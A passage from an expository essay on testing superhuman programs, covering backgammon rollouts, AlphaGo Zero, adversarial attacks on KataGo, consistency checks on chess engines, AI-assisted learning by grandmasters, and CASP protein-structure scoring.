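When results vary this much, chance alone typically shifts the average by about 0.04 points. That is too much for comparing two moves of nearly equal value, so analysts usually play out each move thousands of times. In 1995, this took several hours of computing per decision.

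Rollouts changed how experts played the opening. For 30 years, nearly all of them had "slotted" with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, using the 1 to move a checker from their 6-point to their 5-point. The checker was exposed there, but if the opponent missed it, the player had a good chance to secure a valuable point. In 1992, Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout in which splitting the two rearmost checkers, by moving one from the 24-point to the 23-point, had better results. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments. By 1995, the slot had almost disappeared from tournament play.

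An even more surprising case came from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit a checker and secure his 4-point, and the other two to move two checkers from his 11-point to his 7-point, where they would help block the opponent. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved of his play. TD-Gammon made the same first two moves but used the others to advance two checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point. Players had always regarded the 21-point as the better defensive position, but in TD-Gammon's rollout its own play came out nearly a tenth of a point better, and most experts accepted the result.

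### Whether a program can judge its own moves

In both cases, the program that recommended the unusual move also carried out the rollout. The rollout was still a partial check, because the rules of backgammon determine who wins each game, and a move the program rates highly can still lead to more losses. But TD-Gammon also chose every later move for both sides. If it played badly after a slot, for instance, its rollouts would underrate the slot for a player who knows how to follow it up.

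Tesauro accepted this concern in theory but argued that it mattered little in practice. Players had already done many rollouts with Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that played below expert level. They generally agreed that its results were reliable for choosing moves in most ordinary positions, but less reliable for doubling decisions. TD-Gammon was much stronger, so experts were willing to trust its results almost all the time. Rollouts with weak programs probably work because the same program plays out the positions after both moves, so many of its mistakes affect the two averages equally.

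Tesauro's argument is reasonable, but it relies on experts' approval of a method that was meant to correct them. Tournament results gave some independent support to the split, and later rollouts provide a better check. In those rollouts, the slot is still worse than the split for 4-1 and 5-1 but slightly better for 2-1. The experts were therefore right to change their play for two of the three rolls, but probably went too far with 2-1. Rollouts are most trustworthy when different programs get the same result and the gap between the moves is large.

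### Pollack and Blair's rival explanation

TD-Gammon's success was surprising because self-play had often failed in other games. A program that plays only against itself can keep playing the same few kinds of game and never expose its weaknesses. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that the success came mainly from self-play combined with the nature of backgammon, and that temporal-difference learning was not essential.

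To test this, they replaced Tesauro's method with a much cruder one. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made a copy with small random changes, and had the two play a few games. If the copy won enough of them, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert choices. Networks that learned by playing a fixed opponent did worse than those that played themselves, probably because a fixed opponent soon becomes too easy or stays too hard.

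Pollack and Blair also found that each player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other's pieces. Almost every move could therefore affect the result and teach the program something. The dice also forced the program into a wide variety of positions, and because backgammon has no draws, it could not avoid risk by playing for one.

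In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), Tesauro replied that Pollack and Blair's crude method had produced much worse results than his own. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, and the one most like theirs won nearly 56% of its games, compared with 40–45% for theirs. He estimated the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average tournament player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, he got a win rate of at most 41%. He suspected that the crude method learned only simple rules that give each feature of the board a fixed value, whereas good play often depends on how features combine.

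Tesauro's figures show that the learning method greatly affected the program's strength. They don't refute the claim that backgammon is unusually well suited to self-play, and Tesauro himself had listed the dice among the reasons for his success. He expected chess and Go programs to need another source of variety and to benefit much less from starting with simple rules about individual pieces.

### AlphaGo's human training and move 37

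In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them and try to control more of the board than the opponent. Players have far more possible moves than in chess, and they can't tell who is ahead from a simple count of material. Earlier self-taught Go programs had reached only a weak amateur level.

The London company DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's "policy network" to imitate people by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. The company then improved this network by reinforcement learning. A second network, the "value network", learned from self-play to estimate who would win. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the policy network to concentrate on likely moves and the value network to assess the resulting positions. It also played out positions quickly to the end, much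 as in a backgammon rollout.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The match became famous for move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally avoid this because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan, who was watching, said he had never seen a person play such a move and that it was beautiful.

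AlphaGo won the game, and many professionals came to regard move 37 as brilliant. AlphaGo's developers reported that its policy network, which had learned from human play, put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose the move because its search found that it led to good positions. The program could therefore use the network's suggestions without having to follow them.

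One win doesn't prove that move 37 was the best choice, since players often win despite a mistake. In the fourth game, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had given an equally low probability, and the program responded badly and lost. The low probability meant only that people rarely played the move, and the program could be wrong to neglect it.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop of search and self-play

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a version that used no human games. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules, including how to score a finished game, and its designers made use of the board's grid shape and symmetry. A single network took a position and produced two outputs: p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Starting from random weights, the program repeated four steps:

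1. *Search.* For each move, it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each followed the moves with the best results so far, plus a bonus for moves that the network rated as likely but the search had rarely tried.
2. *Play.* It turned the number of times the search had tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and used them to choose its move. These were usually much better than the network's first suggestions.
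3. *Record the result.* At the end of the game, it labelled every position with z, which was +1 if the player to move had gone on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. *Train.* It adjusted the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then guided the next searches.

The training step reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first part is large when the network is wrong about the winner. The second is a sum over all moves a and is smallest when p equals π. The third, in which c is a small constant, discourages large values of the weights θ. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search changes them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The second part of the loss is then about 1.18, and would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search. If the network estimates v = 0.2 and the player wins, the first part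 is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

AlphaGo Zero was therefore still learning to copy a better player, the same program with time to search. That player improved whenever the network did. During training, Silver and colleagues replaced the current best network only when a new one won more than 55% of 400 games against it, which a network of equal strength would do only about 2% of the time. They also chose the first 30 moves of each training game partly at random and added random noise to the network's suggestions, which supplied the variety that Tesauro had expected Go to need.

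Over three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It rediscovered many standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board and later played new variations more often. It learned in a different order from people and could handle "ladders" only late in training, although beginners meet these long capturing sequences in their first lessons.

### The human-trained and self-taught networks

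To compare the two ways of learning, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games from the same internet server. They measured how often each network's first choice matched the move played in a separate set of professional games, and how well each network predicted the winners. The table also includes a larger self-taught network, which trained for 40 days.

| Network | Matched the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
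|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network agreed with professionals more often, yet the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training, so ranking the two by agreement would have put the weaker player first. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, but their own figures show a lower prediction error for the self-taught program.

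The self-taught program eventually matched about half of the professionals' moves without training on any of them. Its comparison with a network trained on human games applies only to the data used, which came from amateurs. A network trained only on games by the best professionals might have been stronger, though far fewer of those games exist.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), David Silver and Demis Hassabis attribute its strength mainly to the new algorithm, which freed it from "the limits of human knowledge". The 100–0 score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same games, a more modern structure added over 600 rating points, and combining the policy and value networks added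 about 600 more. The 24-hour comparison is more convincing because both networks had the same design.

The larger version of AlphaGo Zero then played AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same algorithm but had started from human games and kept some hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11, so a start from human data was not necessary for reaching that level. The ratings come from a separate tournament with five seconds for each move:

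| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| Version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The Elo formula used in chess predicts a score of about 87 out of 100 from the rating gap between the top two, close to the actual 89. The last row shows that the program still depended heavily on calculation during a game, since its rating fell by more than 2,000 points without the search.

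Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan and Lee when they calculated the ratings, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo would have been unrealistically high. AlphaGo Zero played no people in these tests, but it easily beat programs that had beaten the best humans. This is strong evidence that it was superhuman in ordinary games, although researchers later found ways to defeat top Go programs by exploiting weaknesses that ordinary opponents had not exposed.

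## Testing game programs that no human can beat, 2017–2026

In December 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which generalized AlphaGo Zero's method and learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone. In a later match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

The match showed that AlphaZero was the better player, but not that its moves were correct. Ratings only compare players with one another, so if all the strong players misjudge the same kind of position, none of them loses rating points for it. This became a practical concern once people were too weak to test the best programs, which then mainly played other programs, often trained in much the same way.

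### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program first released in 2019, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Many professionals use it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo.

The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. In self-play, a program searches ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves as it would. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without access to the network's weights. It began with random weights and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, moving to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

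The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer games. The attacker won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played its network's first choice without searching. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

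They trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and this one exposed a misjudgement about Go itself. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Searching more positions before each move helps, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
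|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when searching 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Based only on its games against KataGo, the Elo formula would rate it about 600 points above KataGo. But KataGo easily beats the amateurs who beat the attacker, so no set of Elo ratings can fit all three results.

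People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the trick against several other leading programs. KataGo had been in public use for about three years by then, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

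### Average and worst-case strength

Let S(o) be a program's expected score against an opponent o, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Its average strength is the mean of S(o) over some group of opponents, and its worst-case strength is the lowest value of S(o) for any possible opponent. Suppose a program scores 0.99 against each of 999 opponents and 0.03 against one more:

average = (999 × 0.99 + 0.03) / 1,000 ≈ 0.989

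The weakness barely shows in the average, even though the group includes the one opponent who can exploit it. A normal tournament would probably not include that opponent.

A successful attack sets an upper limit on a program's worst-case strength. When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, its worst-case score is at most 0.027, because Wang and colleagues found an opponent against which it scores only that much. Failing to beat a program doesn't establish a lower limit, because a different attack might succeed.

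Self-play did not protect KataGo against this. An equally strong opponent should punish a program's mistakes, but KataGo's opponent had the same blind spot, so it would rarely have attacked a ring effectively. Pollack and Blair had discussed a similar problem in backgammon. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play do lead to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

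In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attacking program soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that program further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different ring when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

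Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a longer period of this training and two other defences. They trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives results when the defended programs searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
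| Nine rounds of training the defender and an attacker in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The nine-round defence almost always beat the attackers from earlier rounds if it searched enough positions. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker with less than 5% of the computing used for the defender. This attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The training had therefore made attacks harder and meant they required more computing, but it had not removed the weakness.

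The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the problem. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer suspected that this made it bad at judging large rings. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. The new program had the same problem with rings. It was also weaker than KataGo and needed a deep search to reach the level of top professionals. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likelier cause than the type of network, although they didn't test a program trained in any other way.

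Most of the new attacks used rings of different sizes or with different stones inside. People hardly notice these differences, and a player can explain to a beginner how to defend against all of them. The programs learned to handle the examples in their training but did not reliably handle new ones. One attacker exploited a different weakness, winning 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version, at 512 positions per move, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

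Tseng and colleagues thought that training against a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work. But in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

KataGo is still strong in ordinary games. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, as PC Gamer reported in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, but he had a head start. According to the Chinese news site Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he began each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game he avoided fights and protected his lead. Three games allow only a rough estimate, but they suggest that under those time limits KataGo was around two stones stronger than the best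 human. It is superhuman by that measure, although a weaker player who knows the ring attack may beat it without a head start.

### Consistency checks

Contests test whole games, and most games contain no obvious sign of which moves were wrong. To check a program's judgement of a single position, one would need the ground truth, which in chess is known only for endings with few enough pieces for a table like Thompson's. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a way to detect some mistakes without it. They compared a program's answers to two questions that must have the same correct answer, even if nobody knows what it is. They tested four rules of this kind:

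- *Mirroring.* If White and Black exchange positions, and it becomes the other player's turn, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- *Rotation and reflection.* Turning or flipping the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and nobody can castle.
- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the value of the position.
- *Recommended moves.* The value should stay about the same after the move that the program considers best.

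For example, suppose White is to move with a king on e1 and a queen on d1, against a black king on e8 and rook on a8, and castling is not allowed. In the mirrored position, Black is to move with a king on e8 and a queen on d8, against a white king on e1 and rook on a1. The two positions are the same apart from the colours. Suppose a program gives the player to move 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If the program's two values are a and b and the correct value is y, then:

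|a − b| ≤ |a − y| + |b − y|

The values differ by 0.5, so the two errors add up to at least 0.5. One of them must therefore be at least 0.25, though the check doesn't show which.

Fluri and colleagues applied the rules to Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on AlphaZero's method, at a setting where it plays better than any human.

| Rule | Positions tested | Values differed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
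|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Small differences matter little, but the largest ones are serious errors. A rate of 0.09% represents about 180 of the positions tested for rotation and reflection. Those positions were random arrangements without pawns, which seldom occur in games between masters, so the rate is weak evidence of how often Leela goes wrong in normal play. The other tests used positions from real games. In one of these, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

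Searching eight times as many positions cut Leela's failures by a factor of three to about seven. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the inconsistency worse, and it found up to nine times as many large failures. As with KataGo, random testing found far fewer mistakes than a targeted search could. Stockfish, which searches differently, also broke all four rules in some positions.

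A program can pass these checks and still be wrong. One that called every position a draw would obey all four rules. A Go program that misjudges a ring of stones would probably misjudge its mirror image in the same way, so a mirroring test would miss the error. Fluri and colleagues accept that passing doesn't justify complete trust in a program, because the checks can find mistakes but can't show that there are none.

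### Programs that grade people and programs that imitate them

For most players, a strong program is now the judge of their moves. One common kind of score compares the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after its own preferred move with its estimate after the player's move:

score = 100 − (chance after the program's move − chance after the player's move)

If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97. This resembles an agreement score with the roles reversed, except that a player loses little for choosing a different move that is almost as good. The method works well as long as the program's estimates are good. In the games that KataGo lost to the ring attack, its scores would have been very misleading, because for most of each game it gave the eventual winner less than a 1% chance.

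A program that finds the best move may not predict well what a person will play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that existing chess programs were poor at this, and introduces Maia, a program trained on online games to choose the move a person would. Its developers can adjust it to match players at a particular level. They also trained a network to predict when someone is about to make a serious mistake, which could help a teacher or training program choose what the player should practise.

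Maia is built to predict the moves people play in chess, so an agreement score is the right measure. A prediction is correct if it matches the person's actual move, even if that move was bad. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports a score of over 50%, and chess averages more than 30 legal moves per turn. No program could reach 100%, because players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position.

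Even here, the score doesn't fully measure what the developers wanted, because a program can predict many individual moves without having all the habits of the people it imitates. *Modeling the Centaur* also tested whether Maia had habits that researchers had documented in human players. Most of them appeared in Maia's moves, but Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards.

Later work improved the predictions. *Maia-2* (2024) uses a single model that accounts for both players' skill, and it predicted most kinds of move, including many mistakes, better than the original Maia. Maia copies players' decisions without modelling how they think. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) tries to model some of that thinking and reports a 25% improvement over Maia.

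### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned without human games, but McGrath and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network came to represent many things that chess players have names for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that players did not already have and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

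When AlphaZero considers a position, its network produces thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues compared these numbers along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with the numbers along worse lines. They looked for a set of weights, v, that satisfied this condition at each step:

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

Here z is the list of internal numbers, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The researchers chose the set of weights with the smallest total size among those that satisfied the condition, which leaves most of the weights at or near zero. They treated each such set as a possible concept, for example a plan that gradually increases the space a player controls. They also reversed the condition to find plans that avoid something.

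Most of these candidates were useless or already familiar. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in AlphaZero's games described them no better than patterns in human games did.

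Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
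| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

In one puzzle, the natural move was to bring a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and White could later trade the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster solving the puzzle had not combined them. Another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn, was harder to learn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying this concept, then missed AlphaZero's move in a later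 puzzle.

The study gives some evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero even though nobody designed it to stay within Michie's human window. But it had only four participants and no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, although they think such experienced players would look for strange moves anyway. Scoring the grandmasters' answers by agreement with AlphaZero may also have hidden some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another.

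### Whether Go professionals have improved

In the largest study of learning from game programs, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made in ordinary play between 1950 and 2021. Scores rose after superhuman programs appeared. Positions not in the database also began to appear earlier in games, and new moves tended to score higher. The researchers concluded that the programs had helped players break with tradition and make better decisions.

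In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale disputes this. The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work by a related group had found no improvement after that point. Games often last about 240 moves, and the most important decisions usually come after move 60. Professionals memorise standard sequences for the corners and sides, so they could raise their early scores by memorising the ones the program usually plays.

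Minkyu Shin's team had tested for memorisation. They reasoned that it should stop helping once a game reached a new position or a player chose a move other than the program's first choice, but scores had still improved in both cases. Tuesdaybornwhale replies that this test would work in chess but not in Go, because Go players memorise sequences for one part of the board at a time. Almost every game has reached a new whole-board position by move 21, but the moves in each corner may still follow a known sequence. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's own practice games, the full position was new from move 7, but all of the first 36 moves were ones the players had memorised for that part of the board.

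This is a good objection to the test, though one game and one player's experience can't show how much of the improvement came from memory. The lack of progress after move 60 is better evidence, but the scoring method makes it hard to interpret. As tuesdaybornwhale points out, a one-point mistake can lower a player's win probability by 10 to 20 percentage points in a close game but barely changes it when one side is far ahead. If players now open more accurately and their games are closer at move 60, their later mistakes will count for more, which could hide some improvement.

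The data therefore show that professionals' opening moves improved by the program's standard, but not how well the players understand those moves. A clearer test would give players unfamiliar middle-game positions before and after a period of study, and compare those who studied with a program to those who studied without one.

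## Protein structure and protein design, 1994–2026

Protein scientists can settle an argument by making the protein in a laboratory and measuring it. Experiments were therefore the final test from the start, and researchers relied on other measures only when experiments were too slow or expensive. They drew partly on human skill, but unlike chess programmers or the builders of medical programs, they learned mainly from the vast number of working proteins that nature had already produced.

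A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In structure prediction, researchers work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Protein design is the search for a sequence that will fold into a desired shape or perform a desired task. Laboratories can determine a protein's shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but this can take months or years. They deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

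### CASP and the GDT score

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for protein structures that are not yet public and release only the amino-acid sequences. Teams submit their predictions before the structures appear, so nobody can adjust a program to fit the answer. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) describes the 2006 round, in which the assessors did not learn which team had made which prediction until they had presented their findings.

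The main score is GDT_TS, usually shortened to GDT. A computer lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and checks one carbon atom in each amino acid. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, then averages the four figures. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If the percentages are 40, 70, 90 and 100:

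GDT = (40 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 75

GDT gives credit for the parts of a structure that are right. An older measure, the root-mean-square distance, squares each atom's error, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose 95 of 100 atoms are 1 ångström out and the other five, in a loose tail, are 20 ångströms out. The root-mean-square distance is about 4.6 ångströms, which suggests a poor model, but the GDT is 95. A stricter version of GDT, for very accurate models, uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms.

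A score based on atom positions doesn't capture everything that makes a model good. For the hardest proteins in 2006, the assessors used GDT to shortlist models but had to rank them by eye. Another assessor, Randy Read, tried a more practical test of whether a model could help crystallographers work out a structure from their X-ray data.

### Expert groups and automatic servers

CASP has separate entries for expert groups and automatic servers, which are programs that receive a sequence and return a prediction without human help. In 2006 the servers had 48 hours, while expert groups usually had three weeks. Expert groups could see the servers' predictions and often started from them, so the contest compared servers with experts who used servers. Moult and colleagues reported that the gap between servers and expert groups had narrowed substantially over three rounds. They considered this important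 because there were far too many known sequences for people to model one at a time.

The rules still favoured experts in 2020. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, servers had 72 hours and could not see other entries, while expert groups had two weeks for most proteins and could study the servers' results. The table shows that year's average accuracy, from *Protein Structure Prediction*, measured by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. The last column covers proteins that generally had no known relative to use as a template.

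| Entry | Type of entry | All 87 targets | 23 targets without a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Expert group | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| BAKER | Expert group | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| FEIG-R2 | Expert group | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Zhang-Server | Server | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| BAKER-ROSETTASERVER | Server | 0.64 | 0.38 |

Excluding AlphaFold 2, the best expert group was only slightly ahead of the best server. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington entered both an expert group and a server, and the expert group did much better on proteins without a template. Some of that advantage may have come from seeing the predictions of other teams' servers.

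DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the expert category and adjusted a few predictions by hand, but the predictions came almost entirely from a neural network. The network had learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, and for each new protein it also used related sequences from other species. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in the folded protein. The network used such patterns to predict the position of each atom, and it estimated how accurate each part of its prediction was.

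The median GDT of the best predictions at CASP in 2020 was above 90, mostly because of AlphaFold 2. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that CASP's targets are usually harder to predict than a newly solved structure picked at random.

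### What CASP has measured since 2020

In 2022 CASP recorded a similar jump for complexes, groups of proteins attached to one another. For single proteins, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) found almost no further improvement between 2022 and 2024, probably because the predictions were already about as close to the experiments as experimental error allowed.

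GDT measures agreement with an experimental structure, which is itself an estimate of the protein's true shape. Near the top of the scale, a better prediction may therefore score no higher, just as a system graded on its agreement with an expert may get no credit for avoiding the expert's mistakes. Agreement is almost always lower for structures determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, for reasons that nobody fully understands. In 2024, one assessor compared the predictions and the experimental structures with the original microscope data and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. The assessor could do this because researchers had kept the microscope data as well as the final structures.

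Yang-Server, an automated server, scored highest on single proteins at CASP in 2024, although methods with human input had done better for much of CASP's history. It used AlphaFold with a carefully collected set of related sequences. It did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer program, mainly because it had fewer bad failures. Large proteins were still difficult. On 21 proteins or parts of proteins, no team reached a GDT of 90, and all but three of these came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids.

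Experts kept their lead in predicting the shapes of RNA and DNA. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that automated servers had improved but were still worse than human-guided modelling. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think progress on RNA has been slow mainly because there are too few examples. The Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. The best RNA entry combined a traditional method with a neural network.

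For 2026, CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* turned to problems that neural networks had not solved, such as how antibodies attach to their targets. Related sequences help less with antibodies because an antibody and its target have not evolved together over a long period. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputer centre in Tianjin came first in this category and several others. Its system ran several prediction programs and chose among their results. 毛 and 杨 give the team's rankings but not the accuracy of its predictions.

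### Designing proteins by hand: Rosetta, Top7 and Foldit

Early protein designers relied more on human judgement than structure predictors did. Their main tool was Rosetta, a program from Baker's laboratory that estimates how stable an amino-acid sequence would be in a given shape. Its scoring formula combined the physics of atoms with statistics from natural proteins.

In 2003, Brian Kuhlman, Baker and colleagues used Rosetta to create Top7, a 93-amino-acid protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. They first decided where each helix and strand would go. Rosetta then alternated between choosing amino acids to suit the shape and adjusting the shape to suit them. The team made the protein and determined its structure with X-rays, and its backbone differed from the design by only 1.2 ångströms. This was strong evidence that the method could work, but a single protein was not enough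 to estimate its success rate.

Baker's laboratory also turned Rosetta into an online game, Foldit, in which players folded proteins to improve their score. Few players had any training in biochemistry. When the researchers asked them to design new proteins, early designs often scored well but were unlike anything that would fold properly. The researchers treated these designs as signs of faults in the scoring rules and kept changing the rules to exclude them. In 2019, Brian Koepnick and colleagues reported laboratory tests of 146 player designs, of which 56 dissolved and folded into stable single proteins, representing 20 different folds. The detailed structures of four, which the team determined, were nearly identical to the players' models. By then, players could succeed partly because the game's rules contained knowledge that expert designers had previously applied by eye.

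### Native sequence recovery

Making proteins takes time, so developers of design programs wanted a quick test. They took a natural protein, kept the shape of its backbone, removed the identities of its amino acids and asked a program to choose new ones. The score is:

native sequence recovery = positions with the same amino acid as the natural protein / all positions

A program that matches 40 of the 100 amino acids in a natural sequence scores 40%. The natural sequence serves the same purpose as a reference translation in BLEU.

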